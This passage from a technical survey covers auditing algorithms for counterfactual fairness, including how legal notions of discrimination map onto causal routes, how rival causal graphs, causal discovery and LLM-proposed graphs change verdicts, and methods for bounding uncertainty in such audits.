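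The law partly determines which causal routes are acceptable. In US employment law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means a neutral practice that harms one group more. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as Congress amended it in 1991, makes an employer liable for a practice that causes a disparate impact unless the employer shows that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority but did not repeal the statute. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 similarly prohibits direct discrimination, and prohibits indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means are appropriate and necessary.

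The usual translation treats disparate treatment as the direct route, disparate impact as the indirect routes, and business necessity as permission for an indirect route. A 1996 US appeals court ruling that Nabi and Shpitser quote supports the first part. The court asked what the employer would have done had the employee been of a different race and "everything else had been the same", which is close to the definition of a direct effect.

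The translation fails when discrimination depends on motive. An employer who sets a height requirement to keep women out affects them only through height, an indirect route, but treats them worse on purpose. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) finds that existing notions of proxy discrimination are variously based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term has no single clear definition. A graph of applicants' features can represent the first two, but usually does not represent the employer's intentions.

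Necessity also justifies only a particular practice, which is one part of a route. An auditor could ask Berkeley to justify setting different admission rates in different departments, but could hardly ask it to justify women's choices of department. Marking the whole route from sex through department to admission as "allowed" excuses both the rates and the choices. It would be more accurate to judge each arrow separately and record who is responsible for it.

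Regulators also use a purely statistical screen. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guideline, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. Berkeley admitted women at 78% of the men's rate, so an employer with those figures would have attracted attention, whatever causal routes produced them.

### Removing chosen routes from generated text

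*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, extends these ideas to language models that write descriptions of people. In its example, an analyst who needs fictional applicants to test an employment service asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman that includes her education, employment and salary. The graph starts with sex and age, which may be associated. Both can affect education, employment and salary. Education can also affect employment and salary, and employment can affect salary.

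The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but accepts differences that come through education. Naming education as a business necessity allows every route that contains it, including the one from sex through education and employment to salary. The route from sex to salary through employment alone stays forbidden. Resolving variables follow the same rule.

The method, CFG, wraps five steps around the language model.

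1. A language model works out which attributes the request supplies and which it asks for.
2. A statistical model, fitted to survey data, estimates how those attributes go together in the real population.
3. A library of graphs or another language model supplies the causal graph.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and a program alters the data accordingly, keeping each person's rank wherever it changes a value.
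5. The program draws a record from the altered population, and the language model writes a story around it.

The constraint therefore applies to the distribution of the generated attributes. It most resembles Nabi and Shpitser's fair world, except that the output is a sample from that world rather than a prediction about a real applicant.

The paper proves that if the user removes every effect that runs from sex to the later attributes, the generated education, employment and salary have the same distribution for women and men of the same age. The user can also supply age, education and salary and ask for the person's sex, in which case the answer depends only on age. Both guarantees require the right causal graph and an accurate population model. If the user supplies part of a real record, such as a woman's education, that value already reflects any effect of her sex, so the program must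 either overwrite it or produce a mixture of the real world and the fair one.

Allowing some routes but not others raises the identification problem again. According to the paper, this problem is avoided if a user who exempts a variable also exempts its direct causes that sex affects. Exempting education meets this condition. Exempting employment alone doesn't, because education affects employment, and the method then relies on the assumption that people would keep their ranks.

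The experiments used four language models, three US surveys (on drug use, health, and employment), and one synthetic population with known effects. When all effects were selected for removal and nothing was exempted, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. Exempting education in the synthetic data left a salary gap, as intended. When no effects were removed, CFG reproduced the effects in the reference populations more closely than ordinary prompting, step-by-step reasoning, or putting the survey probabilities in the prompt.

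The paper emphasizes that results were similar across the four models. This is not very surprising, because the program fixes the record before the language model writes the story. The experiments mostly check that the altered data have the intended effects and that the stories match the record, as judged by another language model. They do not show whether the same models would discriminate if an employer asked them to rank real applicants. The paper also acknowledges that a story's wording can contain stereotypes even when its facts come from a population with the chosen effects removed.

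## How rival causal models change the verdict

A fairness test that forbids some causal routes and allows others requires a graph that shows them, and experts can draw different graphs. They may then disagree about whether the same predictor is fair, even when they use the same records.

Take a predictor that returns a recorded feature unchanged, Ŷ = X. Suppose X is normally distributed with variance 1 in both groups, and its mean is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. One auditor believes that A causes X:

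X = A + U.

Changing A from 0 to 1 then raises everyone's prediction by 1, so the predictor fails counterfactual fairness. Another auditor believes that an unrecorded factor R, such as the region a family comes from, drives both variables:

A = R,  X = R + U.

Changing someone's A now leaves R alone. X and the prediction stay the same, so the predictor passes.

Both models give A, X and Ŷ the same joint distribution, so more records would not show which model is correct. The demographic parity gap is 1 in both. Mixtures of the two models fit the data equally well. If X = bA + (1 − b)R + U, the effect of A on the prediction is b, but because A and R are always equal, the data look the same for any value of b, including negative ones.

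### Changes that can flip a verdict

The next table gives a small example of each kind of change. In the third row, the first model is W = A + U₁ and X = W + U₂. In the last row, the first model is X = A + U and the second is X = A + (1 − 2A)U, with U symmetric around zero.

| Change to the model | Predictor | Effect of A on Ŷ, first model | Effect of A on Ŷ, second model | What could tell the models apart |
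|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from A to X reversed | X | 1 | 0 | Knowing which came first |
| Hidden common cause replaces the arrow | X | 1 | 0 | A record of R, if R and A sometimes differ |
| Arrow from W to X removed | X | 1 | 0 | The data, since the groups would no longer differ in X |
| Different equations, same graph | X − A | 0 | −2U | Nothing, not even an experiment |

Adding an arrow is the third change in reverse. The last row is untestable for the same reason as the correlation in Silva's example.

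The table has no row for arrows into the label because the counterfactual prediction depends only on the model's inputs and on how A affects them. An auditor who has the model knows which inputs it uses. Two auditors who agree about everything that happens before default must therefore give a fixed predictor the same verdict, even if they disagree about whether A directly causes default. The exception is when one of them uses the label to infer the background variables.

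### Two loan officers and one arrow

Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, measured how much one such arrow can matter when each model also makes the decisions. The experiment used German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants labeled as good or bad risks. Two simulated loan officers have the same graph of gender, age, finances, loan terms and credit risk, except that the first officer's graph adds a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Álvarez fitted both models to 700 applicants and applied them to the other 300. Each model approved anyone it gave at least a 0.70 chance of being a good risk.

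| | Officer with the arrow | Officer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Parity gap, women minus men | −0.594 | −0.170 |
| Effect of gender on approval, interventional | −0.450 | +0.097 |
| Effect of gender on approval, counterfactual | −0.150 | +0.037 |

The officers reached different decisions on 65 of the 300 applicants. Each officer's model produces its own predictions, so the experiment compares two predictors, each judged by its own model, and does not show one predictor receiving different verdicts. If an auditor had judged either predictor with both models, the verdicts would have matched, because the disputed arrow points to the label. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) hold a classifier fixed and vary the graph of its inputs, which is the comparison an auditor of Ŷ needs.

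Much of the difference between the officers comes from the cut-off, because many predictions lie close to 0.70. The two models' predicted chances differ by only about 5 percentage points if every applicant is treated as a woman, and by about 3 if every applicant is treated as a man.

The second officer approves fewer women than men, even though being a woman slightly raises the chance of approval in that model. So the gap must come from other differences between the men and women in the file, such as age.

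The two estimates of gender's effect should nearly agree within each model, because averaging counterfactual predictions over a whole population gives the interventional average. Álvarez attributes the gap between them to individual variation in finances and loan terms, which the counterfactual calculation preserves. A full interventional calculation would preserve it too, so −0.150 and +0.037 look like the safer figures.

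Officers can also agree on the graph but disagree about the strength of an arrow. The estimated weight on the arrow from gender to credit risk was 0.383. Álvarez gave another simulated officer a weight of 0.003, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval, so the data barely establish whether the arrow has any effect. If all applicants are treated as men, this change in weight moves the predicted chances by about 8 points.

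Deleting the direct arrow does not guarantee a smaller effect of gender. When Álvarez replaced the equation for credit risk with boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of model, the interventional effect of gender was larger without the arrow than with it (0.111 versus 0.077, measured as a distance between predicted chances). Álvarez attributes this to the trees recovering some of the gender signal from the mediators.

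### Graphs learned from data

If people disagree about the graph, an auditor might try causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns in a dataset. Three of these algorithms recur in fairness research. PC tests which variables become independent once others are held fixed. FCI is similar but allows for hidden common causes. GES searches for the graph with the best score for fit and simplicity.

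Binkytė-Sadauskienė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, explain that such algorithms often cannot identify a single graph because different graphs can fit the same data, as with the lender's two stories. If A and Y become independent once W is known, W may be a mediator between them or a common cause of both. Knowing that A comes before W rules out the common cause. Researchers usually add such knowledge by sorting the variables into tiers by time and forbidding arrows from later tiers to earlier ones.

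Most discovery algorithms also assume faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellation. If A lowers the label Y directly by as much as it raises Y through a mediator M, A and Y look independent, and an algorithm will wrongly draw an arrow from Y to M. The same mistake can happen with a fair prediction. In the red-car example, an algorithm given race A, the taste for red cars X and the fair prediction X − A would draw an arrow from the prediction to X. A discovery algorithm therefore can't replace the model's list of inputs.

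The published version, also called *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023), includes a test of causal discovery algorithms on 100,000 artificial records with six variables. PC, FCI and GES each found the direction of four arrows and left three undirected, and more records would not have helped. LiNGAM, which assumes that the random errors are not normal, recovered the whole graph when the errors were uniform but not when they were normal. An assumption about the shape of the errors, if true, can therefore settle arrow directions that the other three algorithms could not settle even with more data.

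Binkytė and colleagues calculated the effects of race or sex on the label in real records, trying each permissible direction for the undirected edges. They treated age and sex as unfair mediators in the COMPAS data, and age and marital status in the Adult data. Positive values mean a disadvantage for non-white defendants or for women.

| Data and algorithm | Effect | Arrow towards age | Arrow from age |
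|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, PC | Race on violent reoffending, through unfair mediators | 0.096 | −0.064 |
| Adult, PC and FCI | Sex on income, through unfair mediators | 0.184 | −0.003 |
| Adult, GES | Sex on income, total | 0.196 | 0.157 |

Each row compares two graphs that differ in one arrow, between age and race or between age and sex. In the COMPAS row, reversing that arrow turns an indirect effect against non-white defendants into one in their favour. Across all the algorithms, the total effect of race on reoffending ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. PC and FCI drew a direct arrow from race to reoffending, but GES did not.

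These reversals are less alarming than they look, because neither race nor age causes the other. The two are associated in the COMPAS data because the racial groups have different age profiles, or because of who gets arrested. Binkytė and colleagues put race, sex and age in the same tier, which let the algorithms draw arrows between them in either direction. The standard fairness model would instead place age and sex among the covariates, Z, as Plečko and Bareinboim did. Adjusting for both gives the lowest total effect of race, 0.050. Basic knowledge therefore removes most of the uncertainty about the total effect, but does not settle the disagreement over the direct arrow.

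A reversed arrow can change the direct effect too, although Binkytė and colleagues give a single formula for both directions. Their formula averages over the whole population's values of the third variable, which is right if that variable is a common cause. If it is a mediator, the average should use the values in the group whose attribute changes. At Berkeley, averaging over women's own choices of department gave a direct effect close to zero, while averaging over everyone's choices gives about 4 points in women's favour.

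In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran the same three algorithms on the Adult data and looked for directed paths from race, sex, age and marital status to salary.

| Algorithm | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | Sex has a direct arrow and several indirect paths |
| GES | Sex has a direct arrow; race has no path |
| FCI | Only marital status has a fully directed path |

No path from any of the four attributes appeared in all three graphs. FCI was bound to leave more unresolved because it allows for hidden common causes and the other two algorithms do not. Zanna and colleagues therefore distinguish a path that is absent from one that an algorithm could not orient. They also warn against turning "no race-related path was identified under this specification" into a claim that race has no effect on income. They calculated no fairness measure, so the study shows that the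 graphs differ but not how much the verdicts would differ.

Binkytė and colleagues, using seven variables from the Adult data, found no direct arrow from sex to income with PC, FCI or GES. Zanna and colleagues included further variables, such as race and occupation, and found one with both PC and GES. An auditor who reports only the algorithm omits the choice of variables, which can change whether the arrow appears.

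### Asking a language model for the graph

Language models can generate the arrows of a causal graph from the names and descriptions of variables, without seeing any data. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, tested whether such graphs keep the path on which a fairness conclusion depends. Their reference graph for Alzheimer's disease has 11 variables and 19 arrows. In that graph, sex affects scores on a cognitive test only through brain volume, and the estimated effect is −0.572.

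They compared three ways of questioning the model. In the first, they asked about one pair of variables at a time, and in the second, about the effects of one variable at a time. In the third, their own method, they requested several complete graphs, merged the best and asked the model to improve the result. They ran each method five times and used 100 records to estimate the effect of sex in each graph. The table reports accuracy as F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

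| Method | Average F1 | Runs that kept the true route | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 0.586 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| One variable at a time | 0.653 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Whole graphs | 0.691 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The method with the most accurate graphs was the only one that never reached the right verdict. In four of its five runs, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero. Leaving out the arrow from sex to brain volume counts as only one missing arrow out of 19 in the accuracy score, but it removes the entire effect. The improvement step was partly responsible because it included an instruction to remove weakly justified arrows. In three runs, the model then deleted every arrow out of sex.

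Questioning by pairs instead added a false direct arrow from sex to the test score in four runs, and one run produced a confident verdict with the wrong sign. That error is harder to notice than a protected attribute with no arrows.

A wrong graph can also give the right verdict. From the 100 records, GES correctly found a negative total effect. But its graph had nine routes from sex to the test score, with large effects that mostly cancelled, and the effect along the true route had the wrong sign. That error would have misled an auditor who wanted to judge the route through brain volume.

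The study covers one route in partly artificial data. It used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, a small model now far behind the best, so the failure rate may not apply to current models. The accuracy score's weakness doesn't depend on the language model, though. When a score counts all arrows equally, a graph can score highly even if it lacks the one arrow an auditor needs.

### Whether there is one true model

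Researchers disagree about what these conflicts mean. Binkytė and colleagues refer to a true causal graph that exists but is unavailable. Loftus and colleagues similarly describe a causal model as additional knowledge of the world's structure. On this view, at least one of two conflicting models is wrong, and the remedy is better evidence.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Toward A Causal Framework for Modeling Perception*, treat causal models as part of how individuals interpret information. They consider cases such as a college whose admissions model passes uncertain applicants to human officers, who may read the same file differently. Officers can disagree about which causal arrows exist or how strong they are. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez goes further and avoids the idea of a true model for human systems, because causal models of those systems represent worldviews. Calling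 one officer biased then requires choosing another officer's model as the reference. Álvarez also objects to merging rival models, since that treats disagreement as noise.

This describes decision-makers well. Predicting what two loan officers will do requires knowing what each one believes, because an average of their beliefs would describe neither officer.

The view that no causal model of repayment can be wrong is too permissive as a theory of auditing. Whether gender affects repayment among people with the same finances is a question about borrowers, and a loan officer can answer it incorrectly. If no model could be wrong, an applicant refused by one officer could complain only that another officer disagrees.

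Many disagreements between worldviews are also not about the arrows in the causal graph. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (Lam, 2024) draws causal graphs for different political positions. In Lam's account, people on the right tend to think that a lender who ignores group membership is fair, while people on the left see covert discrimination, because past injustice has shaped applicants' creditworthiness. If the lender corrects for group membership instead, the left considers this fair and the right calls it reverse discrimination.

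For any one lending policy, the two sides' graphs have the same arrows but differ in which variables they colour as biased. Lam also has both sides predict that, in the short term, a lender who ignores group membership will make worse decisions for the disadvantaged group. The political dispute is largely about whether to accept the causal path through creditworthiness as fair. That depends partly on why creditworthiness differs between the groups, a factual question on which the history of lending is evidence.

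Some pairs of rival graphs are both correct because "race" means something different in each, for example race as a prosecutor perceives it in one and race from birth in the other.

Zanna and colleagues take a middle position. They do not regard all models as equally credible, since evidence, theory and the order of events can rule some out. They separate uncertainty about hidden causes and the direction of arrows from disagreement about which causal paths are legitimate. They also accept "unresolved" as a valid finding if the auditor says what is unresolved and what evidence would help.

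A true model may exist even if the records cannot identify it. For the predictor Ŷ = X, b has a true value, but the records fit every value equally well. Álvarez's objection to merging is therefore sound even if there is a true model. Averaging the two auditors' effects of 1 and 0 gives 0.5, which neither of them believes, and hides that one of them considers the predictor fair.

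## Auditing when the causal graph is uncertain

An auditor who cannot tell which causal graph is right can still look for verdicts that hold in every plausible one. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, even though most assume that no hidden causes link the recorded variables, and then to drop that assumption.

### Using only what a partial graph settles

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort features into three groups using the partly directed graph that a discovery algorithm usually returns. Definite descendants of A are descendants in every graph consistent with the partly directed one, possible descendants are descendants in only some of those graphs, and definite non-descendants are descendants in none.

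A feature can be a definite descendant even if no single route to it is certain. Suppose undirected lines link A to B and A to C, no line links B to C, and both B and C have arrows to D. If both lines pointed into A, they would leave a pattern in the data that an algorithm can detect. Without that pattern, at least one line must point away from A, so D is a descendant of A in every graph, while B and C are only possible descendants.

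If A has no causes among the recorded variables, every line at A points away from A. The same rule about meeting arrows then fixes the direction of each later line on the shortest route from A to any feature. Each feature is now either a definite descendant of A or definitely not one, so the auditor knows which features A influences even if other parts of the graph stay undirected.

The auditor can then compare this classification with the model's inputs. If every input is a definite non-descendant, the model is counterfactually fair in every graph that fits. If some input is a descendant, the auditor can't yet tell whether the model is fair, because the model may cancel the effect, as X − A does in the red-car example.

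Zuo and colleagues tested predictors built this way on 100 random linear models, each with 10 variables and 20 arrows. They measured unfairness as the average change in the prediction for a person when A changes.

| Inputs | Unfairness, correct partial graph | Error (RMSE), correct partial graph | Unfairness, learned graph | Error (RMSE), learned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.288 | 0.621 | 0.264 | 0.616 |
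| All except A | 0.200 | 0.637 | 0.203 | 0.631 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 | 0.084 | 1.071 |
| Definite non-descendants only | 0 | 1.137 | 0.079 | 1.112 |

The strict method is perfectly fair when the partial graph is correct, but its error is almost twice that of the full model. When the GES algorithm learned the graph from 1,000 records, the strict method was no longer guaranteed to be fair and was barely fairer than the relaxed one.

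Zuo and colleagues analyzed the records of 395 mathematics students, with sex as the protected attribute. The only definite descendants of sex were study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping sex and these four features barely raised the error, from 3.49 to 3.51, and reduced measured unfairness from 0.76 to zero. However, the zero was guaranteed because they generated the counterfactual students from a graph in the same set they had used to choose the features.

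With dozens of variables, learning even a partial graph takes many statistical tests, and their errors accumulate. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) reduces the number of tests by drawing the graph over clusters of variables, such as one cluster for all medical results. The method targets interventional fairness, which requires the population's distribution of predictions to stay the same whatever value an intervention sets A to. An auditor may also hold some admissible features fixed, such as the result of a strength test for a physical job.

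1. Group the variables into clusters, and learn a partial graph over the clusters.
2. List the sets of clusters that might contain the causes of A. For some sets, the algorithm has to add further clusters.
3. For each set, reweight the records so that the groups match on it, and compare the distributions of predictions.
4. Take the largest difference as the measure of unfairness.

At least one of the listed sets is the right one to adjust for, so the largest difference is a cautious estimate. If the algorithm cannot confirm a set, it splits some clusters and tries again. Chikahara uses the result as a penalty in training, but an auditor could calculate it for a finished model.

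In simulations with 45 variables in 15 clusters, the cluster method had an average unfairness of 0.020, compared with 0.040 for the better of two methods that used graphs of individual variables. Their prediction errors were almost identical. Results varied a lot between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for the cluster method. On the German Credit data, unfairness was 0.173 for an unconstrained model and 0.065 for the cluster method, which ranked applicants almost as well.

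The method assumes no hidden common causes and no loops between clusters. A cluster of education and income would form a loop with health if education affects health and health affects income. Interventional fairness also concerns only the distribution of predictions, so Silva's predictor, which changes individual scores but not their distribution, would pass. If A has no causes in the graph and the auditor admits no features, there is nothing to adjust for, and the criterion reduces to demographic parity.

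### Satisfying several causal models at once

Sometimes the auditor has a few complete models from different experts. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) relaxes counterfactual fairness so that a predictor can approximately satisfy it in every model. Changing A may change a prediction by at most a small amount, ε, in any of the models. During training, a penalty discourages larger changes.

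The two models conflict in the red-car example. In the first model, group membership affects the taste for red cars, so X = A + U. In the second, region determines both group membership and the taste for red cars, so changing A does not change X. Accidents equal U in both models. If a linear predictor has weight λ₁ on A and λ₂ on X, increasing A by one changes the prediction by λ₁ + λ₂ in the first model and by λ₁ in the second. Both changes are zero only if both weights are zero, so everyone gets the same prediction.

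With some tolerance, the most accurate linear predictors are as follows.

| Largest change allowed, ε | Weight on A | Weight on X | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

At a tolerance of ε = 0.4, the predictor is reasonably accurate, but the first expert finds that being in group 1 raises a driver's prediction by 0.4, and the second finds that it lowers the prediction by 0.4, so neither would call the predictor fair without the tolerance. An auditor who reports a pass "under both models" should therefore also report ε, in units that people can judge, such as dollars of premium.

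A reviewer for NIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, and that getting that list is the harder problem. The objection is fair, because a predictor that passes under three models could still fail under a fourth that nobody proposed.

The auditor might prefer to merge the experts' graphs into one. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) explains why merging them by voting on each arrow can fail. Suppose three experts disagree about income, health and education.

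- The first thinks that income affects health and health affects education.
- The second thinks that health affects education and education affects income.
- The third thinks that education affects income and income affects health.

Each of the three arrows gets two votes out of three, but together they form a loop. A general theorem shows that no voting scheme can accept every loop-free graph, always return a loop-free graph, and treat each arrow separately and without bias, unless it copies one expert. Zennaro and Ivanovska no longer treat each arrow separately. They consider arrows in order of distance from the predictor and add each winning arrow unless it would complete a loop. They also remove A and its descendants, either before or after the vote.

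If the experts' graphs are merged by vote before the descendants of A are removed, a feature that only a minority of experts place downstream of A can remain in the predictor. The predictor is then fair under the merged graph but may be unfair under the minority's graphs. An auditor who wants a verdict that every expert would accept should exclude any feature that even one expert considers a descendant of A.

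### Reporting a range over many graphs

When there are too many graphs to list by hand, a computer can generate them. Valério and colleagues do this for a classifier that is already trained.

1. Draw many random resamples of the training records, and run a discovery algorithm on each, with constraints such as "A comes first".
2. List every fully directed graph that fits each result.
3. Fit a linear structural causal model to each graph, and calculate each person's features with A changed.
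4. Run the classifier on the altered records, and count how many predictions switch.

They report the average switch rate and an interval that covers 95% of the graphs. Their first test used 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. The table gives the share of negative predictions from a logistic regression that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1.

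| Knowledge supplied | Graphs | Average switch rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| A does not directly cause X₁ | 209 | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The low average in the first row comes mostly from how the method counts graphs. The totals are consistent with 91 resamples giving an undirected chain A – X₁ – X₂ and 9 giving a graph with all three variables linked. Three directed graphs fit each chain and six fit each fully linked graph, for a total of 273 + 54 = 327. In two of the three chain graphs, A has no effects. The 20.5% would be the expected switch rate only if all 327 graphs were equally likely, so the interval of 0% to 60% is less misleading.

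If the auditor knows that A comes first, one graph remains for each chain and two for each of the others, 109 in total, and the verdict becomes clear. The interval in the last row is also narrow, but it rests on a false restriction, because in the simulation A has no causes and does affect X₁. A narrow interval therefore means only that the graphs agree under the auditor's constraints.

Valério and colleagues then trained classifiers on the COMPAS records of African-American and Caucasian defendants, without race as an input. They placed race, age and sex first in the causal order and allowed no arrows among the three, which left 352 graphs.

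| Classifier | Caucasian to African-American: switch to "will reoffend" | African-American to Caucasian: switch to "will not reoffend" |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7% to 42.3%) | 37.2% (36.7% to 37.3%) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8% to 28.8%) | 28.2% (28.2% to 28.2%) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5% to 29.1%) | 39.1% (37.4% to 41.7%) |

The intervals are narrow for 352 graphs, probably because the equations are linear. When race, age and sex come first in the causal ordering, changing race shifts each later feature by roughly the average difference between the racial groups among people of the same age and sex. Arrows among the later features change the paths the effect takes but not its total size. Most of the graphs therefore give nearly the same counterfactual record, and the verdict depends on the ordering and on the assumption that there are no hidden causes.

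On the Adult data, the audit found no clear discrimination without the ordering, and the result was very uncertain. When the ordering placed sex, race, age and native country first, the audit found with high confidence that the classifiers were unfair to women. The graphs then differed more in their individual arrows, because the ordering had ruled out nonsensical arrows to which the algorithm had assigned high confidence.

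### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

All the graphs in those intervals lack hidden causes. According to Valério and colleagues, the method in Kilbertus and colleagues' *The sensitivity of counterfactual fairness to unmeasured confounding* (2019) instead keeps the graph fixed, varies how strongly the unobserved factors are correlated, and bounds the resulting counterfactual unfairness.

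A linear example shows what such an analysis can reveal. Take the lender's predictor X + 3I again, where moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 raises credit history, X, by 2 and income, I, by 1 on average. Suppose that, within each group, each extra year of history goes with 0.1 more income. Some of that slope, c, may come from a hidden cause such as family wealth, which leaves 0.1 − c as the effect of history on income. The effect of group on the prediction through credit history, which the auditor forbids, is then

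2 + 3 × 2 × (0.1 − c) = 2.6 − 6c.

The forbidden effect is 2.6 if there is no hidden cause and 2 if the hidden cause explains the whole slope. It would be zero only if c were 0.43, more than four times the slope in the records, which would mean that history reduces income. An auditor could safely conclude that the forbidden effect is positive. The total effect is 5 whatever the value of c, so this hidden cause would not change a verdict on counterfactual fairness.

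A hidden cause that links group membership to the features is a more serious problem. If it contributes h to the gap of 5 points between the groups' predictions, the effect of group is 5 − h. The auditor can judge how large h might be by comparing it with the contribution of a recorded variable. For example, if region accounts for 1 of the 5 points, a hidden cause would have to contribute four times as much as region to account for the other 4.

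Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, ask the same kind of question about three defects in the data: labels that differ from the outcome of interest, people missing from the records, and policies that affect the outcome, such as the interest rate on a loan. All 14 benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of these problems.

The method needs only A, Y and Ŷ, each with a limited number of values. The auditor draws a graph of the defect and sets a limit on its size, such as 5% wrong labels. A program then finds the smallest and largest values that a fairness measure can take across all the causal models that fit the data and the limit. The auditor repeats this with larger limits until the range is too wide to be useful.

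A predictor trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds could have the largest possible gap in error rates even with no more than 5% of labels wrong and no more than 5% of people missing. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as expected, because it doesn't use the label.

People missing from the data can affect an audit of counterfactual fairness, even though counterfactual fairness doesn't use the label either. Suppose a share m of the population is missing, and changing A would switch the predictions for a share q of the people in the data. The switch rate in the whole population then lies between (1 − m)q and (1 − m)q + m. If 5% of the population is missing and nobody in the data would switch, up to 5% of the population still could. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues also found that the bounds for counterfactual fairness widen linearly as more people are missing.

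These are worst cases, so a wide range does not show that the true value is bad. Assumptions chosen for convenience can make the range misleadingly narrow. In the COMPAS data, for example, some people reoffend without being caught. Suppose nobody is wrongly recorded as reoffending, and the chance of being caught depends on race but on nothing else that affects the prediction. Recorded reoffenders are then a representative sample of all reoffenders in their group, and the recorded false negative rate is exactly right, however many offences go unrecorded. But if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the recorded rate can't be treated as exact. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues sensibly advise running an analysis with few assumptions first, to see which later assumptions narrow the range.

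### Bounding what the data cannot identify

Even a correct graph often doesn't identify the share of people whose predictions would change if their group changed. The lender's model predicts default for 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. If A is unconfounded, the model would also predict default for 60% of all applicants if everyone belonged to group 0, and for 20% if everyone belonged to group 1. At least 40% of applicants must then have different predictions in the two cases. The share could be as high as 80%, if no one would be predicted to default in both cases. More records would not narrow this range. If the model instead predicted default for exactly half of each group, it would satisfy demographic parity, but the range would be 0% to 100%.

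*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* gives a general way to calculate such ranges when some causes are hidden and the recorded variables are categorical.

1. Run the FCI algorithm, and use background knowledge to narrow down the graphs.
2. Replace each hidden cause with a variable that has a finite number of states. With four yes/no variables that share hidden causes, 17 states are enough to represent both the data and the effect in question.
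3. Draw thousands of sets of equations and probabilities that are consistent with the records.
4. Calculate the effect for each draw, and report the interval that contains 95% of the results.

The paper applies this to Northpointe's COMPAS score and counts a score above 5 as high. The probability of a high score is 25 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for other defendants. The direct and indirect effects of race are exactly zero, and the spurious effect is between 23 and 28 percentage points. The paper concludes that the score is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

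That conclusion comes from the graph, which has no directed path from race to the score, so the effect of race is zero by assumption. In it, hidden causes account for the whole association between race and the defendants' criminal records. Valério and colleagues instead drew arrows from race to the criminal record, included no hidden causes, and found that a quarter or more of predictions would switch. They evaluated their own classifiers rather than Northpointe's score, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But neither interval accounts for the possibility that the other graph is correct, so an auditor who quoted only one would greatly understate the uncertainty.

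The intervals are wide when the graph does not determine a single answer. For people over 30, the direct effect of being treated as younger on receiving a high score is between 3 and 45 points, and the spurious effect of age is between −26 and 32 points. For people with at most two prior convictions, the calculation of age's counterfactual effect did not converge, and the paper gives no result.

The 95% figure refers to the share of draws, and the data give no reason to prefer one draw over another that fits equally well. The starting assumptions about the equations therefore affect where the draws cluster, and an excluded value may fit the records perfectly. The paper suggests using the smallest and largest draws as an approximate worst case, and an auditor should report those too.

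### A model audit statement

The software by Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues stores each analysis in a short file that lists the arrows, the unobserved variables, the conditions for being in the data and the limits on the defect. A written audit needs similar entries in plain words. An audit of the lender's yes/no prediction could read as follows.

| Entry | Statement |
|---|---|
| Variable judged | The model's yes/no prediction of default. The audit does not cover actual defaults or the lender's decisions. |
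| Graph | Credit history is the model's only input, as the builder has confirmed. Group membership may affect credit history. Region may affect both. |
| Criterion | Counterfactual fairness, with group as the protected attribute. Every causal route from group to the prediction counts. |
| Data | This year's applicants. The model predicts default for 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. |
| Assumptions | Credit history does not affect group membership. The findings apply only to people who applied. |
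| Verdict if group does not affect credit history | Pass. No predictions would change. |
| Verdict if group affects credit history and is unconfounded | Fail. Between 40% and 80% of predictions would change. |
| Verdict if hidden causes of any strength are possible | Unresolved. Between 0% and 100% of predictions would change. |
| Overall finding | Unresolved. The verdict depends on why credit histories differ between the groups. |
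| Evidence that would help | Applicants' regions, provided that some regions contain both groups, and earlier lenders' records of whom they refused. |

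## What happens when a causal criterion is enforced

If a lender's model fails an audit, a regulator may demand a new model that passes. The new model changes the predictions, but borrowers default for the same reasons as before, so the label can still depend on the protected attribute.

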